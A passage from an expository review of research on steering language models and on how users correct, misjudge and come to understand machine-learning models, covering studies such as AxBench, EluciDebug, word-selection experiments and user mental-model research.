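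The researchers then selected components by how much turning them up changed the model's confidence about the next word. This improved steering by 52.5% over the previous best selection method, but steering performance was no longer linked to interpretability. The study compares whole autoencoders, so it can't show whether a particular interpretable component will steer well. Still, someone designing a panel of sliders may have to choose between components that users can understand and components that steer well.

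### Imitating a prompt

Some later steering methods beat prompting on *AxBench*. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) first measured how an instruction in the prompt changes a model's activations. They ran the same answer through the model with and without the instruction and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The instruction changed the activations a lot at some words and hardly at all at others, whereas an ordinary steering vector is added with the same strength at every word.

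Suppose a model's answer begins "I would suggest a silver necklace". A preference for luxury matters most just before "silver", where the model could choose "diamond" instead. If the same adjustment is applied at every word and is strong enough to change "silver", it also affects "I would suggest a", which needed no change, and may garble it.

Heyman and Vandeputte therefore made the strength depend on the activations themselves:

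*h* + α × max(0, *w* · *h* + *c*) × *v*.

Training sets *w*, *c* and *v* so that the steered activations resemble those that a successful prompt produces. The middle term is zero where no push is needed. On the smaller Gemma model, the version that steers every layer scored 0.871 and prompting scored 0.731. On the larger model, they scored 1.120 and 1.075. The steered version expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting did, but on the smaller model its answers were noticeably less relevant to the request.

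Prompting also worked better than steering on some other tasks. When Gemma 2 9B had to follow formatting instructions, such as writing a set number of sections, it succeeded 85.7% of the time with a prompt and at most 71.9% with steering alone. Combining the two raised this to 93.1% with almost no loss of coherence, but on other models the combination often made the text less coherent.

### What else changes

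A high *AxBench* score doesn't rule out damage to abilities the benchmark doesn't measure. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues tested 23 methods in October 2026, including Heyman and Vandeputte's, on the same two Gemma models. Besides the target concept, they measured fluency, relevance, general knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and willingness to answer harmful requests.

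No steering method expressed the concepts more strongly than a good prompt without causing more side effects overall. On the larger model, Heyman and Vandeputte's method raised the concept rating by 1.30 points out of 2 but worsened the other measures by an average of 12% of their range. Stronger steering generally caused larger side effects. Very weak steering sometimes improved other abilities slightly, and steering in the opposite direction removed or reversed the gain. This suggests that the vectors encode other concepts along with the intended one. The luxury vector, for example, might also encode formality.

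These results depend on how much weight each side effect gets. Someone using a model to write a comic character may not care if it gets worse at mathematics, while a hospital would care a lot about changes in its truthfulness.

The researchers also steered the smaller model on requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, using methods they had set up for English. The table shows how scores, which are out of 2, changed relative to the unsteered model.

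| Method | Rise in concept: English | Other languages | Loss of relevance: English | Other languages | Loss of fluency: English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Heyman and Vandeputte | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Difference between averages | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| FLAS, which generates a push from a description | 1.06 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.28 |

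Most methods still added the concept in the new languages, but the answers became less relevant and often less fluent. The simple difference between averages added the concept just as strongly as before but did more than twice as much harm to the answers. Someone who checked only whether the answers mentioned the concept would miss this. A user testing a slider should therefore try requests unlike the first one and read the whole answer.

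All these comparisons used fairly small open models. In *AxBench*, prompting scored much higher on the larger Gemma model than on the smaller one, so prompting may be harder to beat on current models. Users of a closed model can't add a vector unless the company that runs it provides a way to do so.

### Who gets the controls

Most tools for looking inside models are for specialists. The survey *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, November 2026) lists eleven examples. Seven let people change something inside a model, and four only let them look. The specialist tools include one for tracing the connections between components and several for browsing large collections of components. Of the three tools for lay users, only TalkTuner offers any control. The other two display a chatbot's likely traits, such as sycophancy. The list is incomplete, since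 it omits *Steerable Chatbots*, but it gives an idea of the balance.

Simplifying steering tools for laypeople requires deciding what they would use them for. *Designing Intuitive Interfaces for Feature Steering of LLMs* (2025) found that existing interfaces overwhelmed people with options. In its user tests, laypeople got the most value from creating a persona for a particular purpose, so the paper presents a simpler interface built around personas, with steered and unsteered answers shown for comparison. Creating a persona is easier than correcting a hidden fault such as CLIP's bias about nurses. Users can judge the tone of an answer by reading it, but they have to suspect a hidden fault before they can know which slider to move.

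## When do users' corrections make a model worse?

Users usually correct a model because of one wrong answer, but the correction can also change other answers, which they may never see. In EluciDebug, strengthening the word "stanley" pushed messages about players towards baseball. Steering a language model towards one topic made its answers less relevant.

Qu, Arguello and Wang give an example of a clue that can lead users to make a bad correction. In product reviews, the word "problems" predicts a positive review, probably because satisfied customers write "no problems". Suppose 100 reviews contain the word, 70 of them are positive, and their other words are evenly balanced, so "problems" decides the answer. The classifier labels all 100 positive and gets 70 right. A user looks at one of the 30 mistakes, a complaint about constant problems with a kettle, and tells the classifier to treat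 the word as criticism. The classifier now gets all 30 negative reviews right but all 70 positive reviews wrong.

### Choosing words for a sentiment classifier

Wu, Weld and Heer (2019), in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, tested whether sensible-looking corrections of this kind help on average. They asked 25 students and researchers with some knowledge of machine learning to improve a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. Each person's classifier learned from 400 reviews and used about 6,460 words and short phrases. The software showed the 56 most informative words one at a time, each with ten snippets from reviews and the classifier's F1 scores with and without the word. It retrained the classifier each time a participant dropped a word.

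The F1 scores came from a development set of 100 reviews that were not in the training data. The software used this set to give feedback. The researchers also had a test set of 2,500 reviews that the participants did not see.

| Average F1 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Development set | 0.767 | 0.807 |
| Hidden test set | 0.774 | 0.763 |

The fall on the test set was not statistically significant (p = 0.230), so the experiment shows wasted effort more clearly than harm. The scores on screen had risen by four points, but none of that gain carried over to new reviews.

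Wu and colleagues blame overfitting. With only 100 reviews, dropping a useless word might happen to correct three answers and spoil one. Keeping that change gains two points on those reviews but doesn't help on others, and a person making 56 decisions has many chances to keep such changes. Overfitting may not be the whole explanation, because the participants relied mainly on their own sense of the words. A word's emotional strength influenced their choices about three times as much as the scores did. They dropped 28 words on average, and 14 of those choices agreed with the scores, compared with about 13 expected if they had ignored the scores.

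The researchers then simulated 97,200 runs of word selection with different datasets, algorithms and rules for accepting a change. Selecting words by their scores, their meanings, or a mix of the two did not improve the classifiers on average. But word selection helped on average with 500 labelled examples and hurt with 5,000.

This may explain why other studies are more hopeful. In *InterActive Feature Selection*, Raghavan, Madani and Jones found that advice about words could improve text classifiers significantly if it came from an oracle, an ideal adviser who knows which words predict best. According to Wu and colleagues, Raghavan's experiments used at most 50 training documents. EluciDebug's word controls also had their advantage when labels were scarce. A classifier trained on thousands of examples has often learned most of what a person would tell it, but the person's mistakes can still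 make it worse.

### The same advice, used in two ways

Some of the harm comes from how software applies a correction. In *Interacting Meaningfully with Machine Learning Systems* (Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues, 2009), 13 students without computer science backgrounds looked at printed emails that a program had sorted into folders, with explanations of its choices. They could write any correction they liked on the printouts. The researchers later gave the students' advice about words to a naive Bayes classifier, which they trained on 61 messages from two folders and tested on 371 others.

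The first version turned the advice into constraints. The software deleted any word whose importance a participant had lowered. If a participant had raised a word's importance, the software gave the word a positive weight and required it to predict the folder better than the ten best predictors the participant had not chosen.

That last requirement can force a classifier to contradict its own data. Suppose 70% of messages containing "family" belong in the Personal folder, and 90% of those containing "weekend" do. A participant stresses "family" and doesn't think of "weekend". The classifier must then rate "family" as the better clue, so its estimate for at least one of the two words must be wrong.

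With these constraints, the classifier was less accurate than when it learned only from the participants' corrected folders. Accuracy was about 5% lower with advice people gave after seeing important keywords, and about 3% lower with advice they gave after seeing a similar message. The keyword advice helped only 3 of the 13 participants' classifiers. Some advice was redundant because participants tended to pick words the classifier had already learned, namely the most prominent ones in a folder, such as "enron" for a folder of news about the company Enron.

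Stumpf and colleagues then used the same advice to build a second, very simple classifier, which filed each message in the folder whose chosen words appeared in it most often. The two classifiers together filed the unsorted messages, and the ones they filed most confidently were added to the training data. With the keyword advice, this method beat folder corrections alone for 11 of the 13 participants. It helped most where folder corrections had left accuracy below 50%. With the other advice, it helped 7 of 12 participants, and the average gain was not significant.

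Other evidence could now outweigh a participant's words, which is probably why mistaken advice did less damage. The method needs plenty of unsorted messages, and the experiment is small. The participants also never saw how either classifier responded, so they couldn't take back advice that had gone wrong.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Advice can also make a model overconfident if it only repeats the model's own estimate. Suppose a model estimates from its training data that there is an 80% chance that "sturdy" matters to a product's rating. The software shows this figure to a user who has no opinion, trusts the model and answers 80%. If the software treats the answer as independent evidence, it multiplies odds of 4 to 1 from the data by 4 to 1 from the user, which gives 16 to 1, or 94%. The model becomes more confident although the user added no information, even if the pattern was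 an accident of the training examples.

Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2017), in *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction*, call this double use of data. Their remedy divides out what the user was shown. Written as odds, it is

new evidence = [*u* / (1 − *u*)] ÷ [*m* / (1 − *m*)],

where *m* is the model's estimate and *u* is the user's answer. For the user who repeats 80%, the new evidence is 4 ÷ 4 = 1, which leaves the model's estimate alone. A user who answers 90% has odds of 9 to 1, so the new evidence is 9 ÷ 4 = 2.25. Multiplying the model's odds of 4 by 2.25 gives 9 to 1, so the estimate rises to the user's 90%. Without the remedy it would rise to 36 to 1, or 97%.

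Daee and colleagues tested this with 48 students and researchers and analysed the results from 45 of them. Participants moved sliders to show how relevant 70 words and phrases were to the star ratings in reviews of kitchen products. The sliders started at the model's estimates for 22 people and at zero for the other 23. The model was trained on 500 reviews, and the table gives its average squared error, in stars, on 4,649 others.

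| Advice | Error |
|---|---|
| None | 1.835 |
| From people who had not seen the estimates | 1.749 |
| From people who had seen them | 1.744 |
| The same advice with the remedy | 1.705 |

Double counting reduced the benefit of people's advice but did not make the model worse than having no advice. The remedy made the improvement 43% larger and helped with all 22 people's advice. Seeing the model's estimates clearly swayed some answers. The model estimated a 20% chance that "heavy" was relevant, and people who saw that figure answered 36% on average, compared with 52% for those who didn't.

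The remedy may discard some real agreement, because it assumes that people take full account of the estimate on screen, and 10 of the 22 said they had not considered it much. Answers from people who never saw the estimates still had a correlation of 0.33 with them, presumably because anyone can tell that "great" matters. The remedy reduced the correlation to about zero.

### Labelling with the model's opinion in view

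Users can also feed a model's mistakes back into its training data by accepting wrong predictions. *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (Ghai, Liao and colleagues, 2020) studied this with 36 online workers, who judged from census details such as age and occupation whether people earned more than $80,000 a year. The system selected the cases where the model's prediction was least certain. Twelve workers saw only the details, twelve also saw the model's prediction, and twelve saw the prediction with a bar chart of the five factors that influenced it most. Everyone labelled 20 cases for a model at the start of training and 20 for one already trained on 200 answers.

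The effect of the charts depended on how well people knew the task, which the researchers judged from 20 practice cases. People who had done well in practice labelled more accurately when they saw the charts than when they saw predictions alone. The others labelled less accurately with the charts and accepted more wrong predictions. Psychologists call this anchoring, the pull of a figure or opinion that a person sees before making a judgement.

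Workers with no experience of AI had very high trust in the model when they saw neither predictions nor charts, and the charts made them more cautious. Workers with some experience found the charts more demanding, perhaps because they examined them more carefully. The charts reduced satisfaction only among people who said they didn't much enjoy effortful thinking.

These differences are tentative because each group had only 12 people, so half a group is about six. The anchored labels did not measurably harm the models. The new model reached 67.0% accuracy when people saw only the details, 64.2% with predictions and 64.0% with charts, and the improvements did not differ significantly.

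### Does correcting a model lower trust in it?

People also need to judge whether a model is improving as they correct it, and correcting may affect that judgement. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) showed 153 people a supposed face detector's results on 90 photographs, including 18 mistakes. One group fixed the mistakes by deleting and drawing boxes, and believed the detector was learning from them. The other group only said whether each result was right. The first group trusted the detector less and thought it less accurate, even when its accuracy rose from 70% to 90% during the session.

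Those groups differed both in what they did and in what they believed. Honeycutt and colleagues tested the two separately in their 2026 paper. They used 107 people, some from the first experiment, and a detector that was always 80% accurate. Believing the detector was learning made no difference. People who redrew boxes thought it had changed for the worse, compared with people who only judged its answers. But the two groups no longer differed significantly in trust or in estimated accuracy, so the broader claim rests mainly on the 2020 result.

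Other studies have found that control makes people happier with a system. In one described by Honeycutt and colleagues, people who could adjust a research paper recommender judged the same recommendations to be more relevant. In the experiment by Smith-Renner and colleagues, being able to give feedback made people less frustrated with a weak classifier. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that redrawing a box around a face means fixing an obvious mistake, which makes the mistake memorable, whereas adjusting recommendations means shaping a system to one's own taste. Their experiments on textbook passages found no such effect, which fits this explanation. However, those experiments also showed people the important words, so the type of task was not the only difference.

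### Safeguards

An undo button like EluciDebug's is easy to add, but users have to notice the harm before they can undo it. That is harder when the scores they see are going up, as they were for participants in the film-review experiment. The main EluciDebug experiment can't show how much undo helped, because the other version of the tool had no word controls to undo.

The evidence is better for a held-out test set, since only the hidden reviews showed that the four-point gain was false. The set has to stay hidden, because Daee and colleagues warn that if users keep checking the score and adjusting the model to raise it, the held-out examples become more training data. Wu and colleagues suggest a "reusable holdout", which protects a set so that people can check against it many times, but they did not test one. Even a hidden set can give a misleading score if it shares the training data's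 faults, as with the cows on grass.

A user would notice the mistake with "problems" immediately from a list of every changed prediction, which would show 30 reviews fixed and 70 broken. EluciDebug similarly shades messages that have changed folder, though its experiment did not test the shading separately either. For a language model, a user could save earlier requests and rerun them after each correction, much as *Evalet* tested revised marking criteria on other outputs.

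Software can also limit the effect of a single correction, but the results depend on the kind of limit. Stumpf and colleagues tried looser and stricter constraints and found little difference in accuracy, although deleted words stayed deleted at every setting. In simulations by Wu and colleagues, word selection seemed to help when complex models were penalized very strongly, but only because the models were poor to begin with. Dividing out the model's own estimate and treating advice as a vote both worked better.

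However, software that lets the data overrule users can reject corrections that the model badly needs. If someone tells the cow classifier to ignore grass, 950 of its 1,000 photographs fit the rule that the user is trying to remove, so the software would reject the correction.

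## Why are a model's failures hard for its users to understand?

People often make bad corrections because they have the wrong idea of why a model failed. One user, for example, told a classifier to treat "problems" as criticism without thinking of satisfied customers who write "no problems". Failures are hard to understand partly because models can rely on patterns nobody would think of. Interfaces also hide useful evidence, and people reason about software as they would about other people, which doesn't always work.

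### Expecting human reasons

In *How it Works* (2007), Tullio, Dey and colleagues gave staff in a university's human resources department a computer's estimate of how interruptible each of four managers was, to use alongside cues such as a closed door or the sound of talking. A model for each manager based the estimate on keyboard and mouse use, open windows on the computer, nearby wireless networks and sound in the office. A screen by the door showed the estimate as a colour, from red for busy to green for free. In cross-validation, the models matched the managers' own reports 94% to 98% of the time. Over six weeks, the researchers interviewed eight of the managers' staff, none of whom knew anything about programming or machine learning.

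The staff expected the software to use clues that made sense to them. They often named the manager's calendar, but the software never read anyone's schedule. It also couldn't detect whether the door was closed or the manager was in the room, so a screen might show green outside an empty office.

Tullio and colleagues left some of the models' features off the screens shown to staff because these features reflected small quirks in one manager's data and were hard to interpret. For one manager, the features they considered suitable to show were 86.5% accurate on their own, compared with 98.2% for the full model. The staff could not have learned from that screen what the rest of the model was doing.

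A model's failures are hard for its users to understand partly because the model picks up any pattern that predicts well, and partly because people look for patterns that mean something. In the EluciDebug experiment, people who saw no explanations did well with obvious words but missed most of the subtle ones.

### Theories that survive the evidence

The eight workers had four different theories of how the screens worked.

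| Theory | Workers |
|---|---|
| The software applies simple rules, such as "red if the manager is on the phone" | 2 |
| It recognises what the manager is doing and looks up how important that is | 2 |
| It compares the manager's activity with past averages | 3 |
| The manager sets the colour by hand | 1 |

The theory about past averages was closest to the truth. Tullio and colleagues expected people to revise their theories as they gained experience, but the workers mostly made small fixes that left the overall structure of each theory almost unchanged. One worker added a "confused" state to explain a screen that kept switching colours.

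The worker who thought the manager set the colour by hand kept that belief throughout. When the screen was red but the manager was free, they assumed the manager had finished a task and not yet pressed the key. This worker was among the half of the staff whose screens also listed up to three features behind the current estimate, such as keyboard activity, but they thought the list was there to justify the manager's choice.

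The workers' beliefs about what the software could sense did change. They named fewer sensors as the weeks passed, and a larger share of those were right. But they named about two correct sensors on average in both the first and last weeks, so they improved by dropping wrong ideas rather than learning new ones. Their reasons for dropping an idea weren't always good. One worker correctly ruled out cameras because they seemed "too Big Brother". Another wrongly ruled out sound because the colour had not changed after a conversation in the manager's office.

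The list of features made no measurable difference, but with about four people in each group, the study could have detected only a very large effect. Workers who learned of a new sensor from the screen had usually forgotten it by the next interview. Tullio and colleagues suspect that the screens gave the wrong kind of information, because they listed inputs but didn't explain how the software combined them or what it had learned in training. If so, the interface was part of the reason the workers' theories stayed stable. The study itself may also have contributed, because the workers rarely compared notes, and some worried that doing so would be cheating.

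Users also struggle to choose between explanations when they have seen few failures. A classifier might fail because of one property of a photograph when a user could also suspect 100 others, each present in half of all photographs independently of the rest. After one failure, about 50 wrong explanations would still fit. After two, about 25 would, and it would take seven failures to bring the expected number below one (100 ÷ 2⁷ ≈ 0.8). In practice, many properties occur together. If two always do, ordinary failures can't show which one is responsible, so someone has to make a photograph that has one without the other.

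A user can ask a chatbot why it made a mistake. The reply is more generated text, not a readout of the activations that produced the first answer, so it can be plausible and wrong. It is best treated as a theory to test. For example, if the chatbot attributes the error to an ambiguous word, the user can replace that word and see whether the error goes away in a new conversation.

### Choosing what to change

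A user with a good general idea of what is wrong still has to turn it into a specific change. The 2011 email tool that preceded EluciDebug let people drag bars to adjust the importance of about 6,000 words. Kulesza and colleagues asked 22 students without a computer science background to use it in pairs, so that they would discuss what they were doing. Each pair had 40 minutes to sort messages into five folders while improving the classifier. The researchers then used the transcripts to classify every difficulty the students mentioned.

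The pairs ran into 29 difficulties each on average, and filed only 16 messages. Choosing which word or message to adjust accounted for 40% of the difficulties. One pair considered "working", "scheduling" and "scientist" for a message and found that each could just as well belong to another folder. Trouble choosing a word was followed by more trouble choosing a word 19% of the time. Difficulties were as common at the end of the session as at the start, so practice didn't seem to help, at least within 40 minutes. Pairs with less confidence in their computer skills ran into more difficulties, although the counts depend on what people happened to say aloud.

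Only 12% of difficulties were about which way or how far to move a bar. By contrast, in an earlier study of beginners learning ordinary programming, the most common difficulties were using the tools properly and making sense of unexpected results. Kulesza and colleagues suggest that the results differ because a programming language has a small number of constructs that each work differently, whereas their tool had one simple control, repeated thousands of times. EluciDebug later made it easier to choose which bar to move by cutting the list to 10 words.

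Another 28% of difficulties concerned how changes combined to produce the predictions on screen. One student asked why everything was going into the Personal folder. The confusion was reasonable, because the classifier considered the words missing from a message as well as those in it. Suppose the word "please" has a probability of 0.5 in the Systems folder, and a user drags it down to 0.1. The Systems score of a message that contains "please" falls to a fifth of its previous value (0.1 ÷ 0.5). For a message without the word, the relevant probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9, so its score becomes 1.8 times as high. Dragging one bar therefore changes the Systems score of every message in the inbox, even if most of them don't contain the word.

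The tool recalculated everything immediately and marked in red the messages whose predicted folder had changed. But after several adjustments, the marking doesn't show which one caused a change. The interaction between words comes from the model and occurs in any classifier that adds up many clues. Whether users can trace a changed prediction to a particular adjustment depends more on the interface.

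### Causes spread over many parts and examples

In *What are they not telling me?* (Cinca, Costanza and colleagues, 2025), 20 newcomers built classifiers during a two-hour tutorial on Weka, a program that requires no coding. Most were researchers or students, and many had a background in statistics or data analysis. Participants found decision trees the easiest kind of model to understand, because the trees resembled how they would have approached the problem themselves. Eight had trouble with random forests, which combine the answers of many decision trees.

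When a single decision tree gives a wrong answer, a user can follow one path through it and find the test that went wrong. If 60 of the 100 trees in an ensemble vote for the wrong answer, the user has 60 paths to check, and perhaps none of them looks especially bad. Errors in neural networks are even harder to trace, since thousands of weights may contribute to one answer.

Visualizations of the models gave participants only limited help. Weka can draw a map of the answer a classifier gives for each combination of values of two measurements. One of the participants' datasets described shapes by eight measurements, so there were 28 possible maps, and a rule that depends on three measurements at once might not be visible on any of them. Participants also used a table showing which shapes the classifier had mistaken for which. They found it useful, but many complained that it didn't explain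 the mistakes or suggest how to fix them.

Some misunderstandings came from the teaching material. One method in the tutorial labels a new flower by looking at the *k* most similar flowers in the training data. A diagram of this helped four participants, but seven were unsure what *k* meant or thought it was a fixed distance. The method uses the nearest flowers however far away they are, so it can confidently label something that isn't a flower. Someone who thinks *k* is a fixed distance would expect the model to give no answer for a flower unlike any it was trained on.

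Some participants also misunderstood what counts as a fault. They wanted to remove unusual examples from the training data because these examples lowered the model's performance. For the cow classifier, that would mean deleting the 50 mismatched photographs from its collection. The background rule would then score 100%, with no evidence left against it. The participants also chose models by accuracy alone, as other non-experts do, even though they had talked sensibly about bias.

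Cinca and colleagues taught people to build models rather than repair them. Their volunteers were unusually well educated, so other people would probably find the task harder. But expertise only partly helps when an interface is unclear. Of the eight machine-learning specialists who steered CLIP with sliders, only one understood what the sliders changed.

A model's behaviour can also depend on the order of its training examples. Sanchez, Caramiaux and colleagues (2021), in *How do People Train a Machine?*, watched 12 novices teach a neural network to recognise sketches, a few drawings at a time. The novices used quite different strategies, which affected how well their models worked. The order of the sketches also mattered, particularly early in training. Making simple changes to a drawing helped the novices understand the network, but some of their confusion came from properties of neural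 networks themselves.

The order of training examples can affect what a model learns. For example, a simple model might have a single weight that starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each training value it receives. If the values are 8 and then 4, the weight moves to 4 and stays there. If they are 4 and then 8, it moves to 2 and then to 5. Two people who supplied the same examples in different orders would get different models, and they couldn't explain the difference by comparing the examples alone. Larger training runs usually go through the data many times in a shuffled order, which reduces the effect. It is stronger when a person adds a few examples and the network learns from them immediately.

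A failure's cause also doesn't have to lie in any particular group of training examples, as Rosser and Lee found when they tried to filter out a language model's habits. A user who searches the latest batch of data for the responsible examples may find a few that fit and wrongly conclude that they caused the failure.

### Repairing a prompt

Users can struggle to correct a model's failures even when they only have to change the prompt, which doesn't require training the model or knowing about its parts. *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (Babe, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) studied 120 beginning programmers at three institutions, who described programs in words for a language model to write. The problems were at the students' own level. Software automatically checked whether the results were correct, so the students didn't have to notice failures themselves, only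 work out what to change. They still struggled with both writing and editing prompts.

A prompt can fail because it is unclear or because it asks for something the model can't do. Rewriting helps in the first case, but in the second the user has to give up or use a different tool. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) note in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* that users are often unsure whether the mistake is theirs or the software's.

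Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can succeed once and fail the next time. If a prompt works half the time and a user makes a pointless edit after it fails, the edited prompt will still have a 50% chance of working on its first try. If it works, the user may credit the edit and reuse it in later prompts. Running each version ten times would usually expose the mistake, but that is a lot of work to check one edit.

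People designing a chatbot have to think about conversations they will never see. Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, found that people without expertise in AI failed to test for unintended behaviour across the range of situations that might come up. For example, somebody writing instructions for a cooking assistant might see one rambling reply and add "keep your answers short". The next reply is shorter, so the problem looks solved, but the assistant may now leave out an allergy warning in a conversation the designer never tried. As with the word "please", fixing one case can break others, but the chatbot designer has no inbox on screen in which other predictions turn red.

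### Expecting one success to carry over

Nobody can test a general-purpose model on everything, so people infer what it can do from a few answers. We can fairly safely assume that a colleague who can solve a hard physics problem can also do simple arithmetic. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people make such inferences about language models. They asked people how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and asked them to reconsider. They collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 sets that ranged from law to puzzles.

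For most pairs of questions chosen at random, seeing a model's answer to one didn't change people's expectations about the other. When it did, different people made fairly consistent inferences, but these were often wrong. For instance, Llama-2 70B correctly worked out the positions of players in a puzzle about a football match but failed on another puzzle with almost the same wording. It also calculated a quantity in economics correctly but got a plain arithmetic problem wrong. In both cases, seeing the correct answer made people more confident that the model would get the other question right.

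People often judge what a model can do from a few of its answers, and Vafa and colleagues point out that this can make a more capable model give worse results in use. For example, suppose a person has ten questions each in arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus. One model can do only arithmetic. The person soon realises this, gives it only the arithmetic questions, and gets ten right answers. A second model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The person tries it on a few questions it can answer, decides that it is good at mathematics, and gives it all thirty. It gets the ten single-variable questions wrong, even though the first model would do no better on any of the thirty.

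To see how well real models matched people's expectations, the researchers calculated

score = [sum of *b* over right answers + α × sum of (1 − *b*) over wrong answers] ÷ [number right + α × number wrong],

where *b* is a person's belief, from 0 to 1, that the model will answer correctly. The score is 1 if people are certain of success whenever the model is right and certain of failure whenever it is wrong. The number α sets how much the wrong answers count. A value of 1 suits someone who will use a model whenever it is more likely than not to be right, and 99 suits someone who needs to be 99% sure.

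| Model | Score with α = 1 | Score with α = 99 |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7 billion weights) | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70 billion weights) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored best when right and wrong answers counted equally and worst when wrong answers counted far more. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence. But the differences in the last column are tiny. They are based on 500 sampled pairs of questions and on beliefs predicted by software trained on the survey, not beliefs people stated about these particular models. The scores themselves are more striking. When α is 99, nearly the whole score comes from wrong answers, so the eight models' scores of 0.38 or 0.39 mean that people would give each model roughly a 60% chance of being right on questions it gets wrong. Current models get far more of these questions right, which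 leaves fewer errors to misjudge but may also make the remaining ones harder to anticipate.

More experience doesn't necessarily correct these expectations. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expected an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence against this. They also tended to overestimate the AI's performance relative to their own. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that feedback can't fully remove such misperceptions because users have to infer a model's capability from a limited number of results.

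Anthis and colleagues tested how 577 American adults responded to different patterns of AI errors. Each person watched an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams from written descriptions. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. People then said how much they would pay to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success.

Average bids fell from $0.27 after one failure to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the same rate, and cared only about average winnings, would have bid $0.45 after one failure and $0.25 after five. As failures increased, people lowered their bids much less than such a bidder would have. The comparison is rough because participants had to write the prompts themselves and may have doubted their own ability.

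The researchers had expected failures on simple diagrams to discourage people more, because a person who can draw a complex diagram can normally draw a simple one. Bids were $0.23 after failures on simple diagrams and $0.25 after failures on complex ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. In a questionnaire, though, failures on simple diagrams lowered people's expectations of AI more.

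Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept a tool with strange weaknesses if those weaknesses are easy to learn. Calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and can't hold a conversation, but people don't find this confusing. In the experiment, the failures followed a simple rule about the size of the diagram, and participants saw all ten results in order of difficulty. A language model's failures rarely follow such a simple rule, and its users rarely see them in order of difficulty.

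## What helps users form an accurate picture of why a model fails?

To find out what helps people understand a model's failures, researchers need a way to measure understanding. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, they usually interview people, as Tullio and colleagues did with the office screens, or question them while they work. Scored tests make explanations easier to compare, but each kind of score misses something. Researchers are still studying these methods, which are also a subject of a September 2026 workshop, *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026).

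### Predictions, reasons and confidence

A simple test is to have people predict the model's output. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked people what price a model would predict for an apartment and calculated

simulation error = |model's prediction − person's guess of it|.

If the model predicts $900,000 and the person guesses $1.1 million, the error is $200,000. A small error doesn't always mean the person understands the model, because someone who knows the local housing market may guess well without knowing how the model works.

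Asking people why a system produced an output tests their understanding of the cause more directly. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) played people songs that a music recommender had picked for them and asked why each one had been chosen. They scored the answers by subtracting the number of incorrect statements from the number of correct ones, then converted the result to a scale from 0 to 10. This method favors people who say more, since someone who makes six correct statements and three wrong ones gets a higher raw score (3) than someone who makes only two statements, both correct (2).

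An earlier experiment also took confidence into account. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012), in *Tell Me More?*, asked six multiple-choice questions about a different music recommender, such as which of four actions would best get it to play more artists like the Beatles. The score was

score = sum of (correctness × confidence),

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and confidence runs from 1 to 4 depending on how many options the person felt able to rule out. Suppose two people each get four of the six questions right. If one has a confidence of 4 on the right answers and 1 on the wrong ones, the score is 16 − 2 = 14. If the other has it the opposite way round, the score is 4 − 8 = −4. The second person would probably make bad corrections without hesitating.

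### Teaching people how a recommender works

AuPair, the recommender in the 2012 experiment, was an internet radio station that people could adjust by rating songs, complaining that one was too mellow, or telling the software to prefer or avoid words such as "garage rock". Sixty-two people aged 18 to 35, only one of them familiar with computer science, used it for five days. Everyone had a 15-minute lesson on the controls, and thirty had another 15 minutes on how the software worked, including how it used descriptions from music charts and websites to decide which artists were similar.

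Part of the extra lesson covered a common way of weighting words, in which a word counts for more if it describes few artists. One version gives each mention of a word a weight of

ln(number of artists ÷ number of artists described with that word).

AuPair had about 5,300 artists. If "oldies" described 1,000 of them and "Merseybeat" described 10, "oldies" would have a weight of ln 5.3 = 1.7 and "Merseybeat" a weight of ln 530 = 6.3. A user who knows this will steer the station with the rarer word.

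People who had the extra lesson scored higher on the test immediately afterwards (p = 0.004) and again after five days (p < 0.001). Neither group's average changed significantly over those five days, so using the software did not noticeably improve either group's understanding on average. But the musicians Fiebrink studied learned from playing with their models, perhaps because they heard the result of each gesture immediately. A playlist gives slower and more ambiguous evidence, since the software may play a song for many reasons.

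Kulesza and colleagues wrote the lesson by going through each control and explaining how the software responded to it, and then tested people by asking which control to use. Because the test was quite close to the lesson, the result shows that people can learn and remember this kind of explanation, but it is weaker evidence about whether they could explain a failure that the lesson hadn't covered.

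The extra knowledge didn't seem to burden people. Those who had it reported no more mental effort than the others, and 22 of the 30 became more confident with computers over the five days, compared with 16 of the 32 others. The researchers tested only whether 22 of 30 differed from an even split. Comparing the two groups directly gives a p-value of about 0.06, so it's unclear whether the lesson caused the difference.

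### How much an explanation should include

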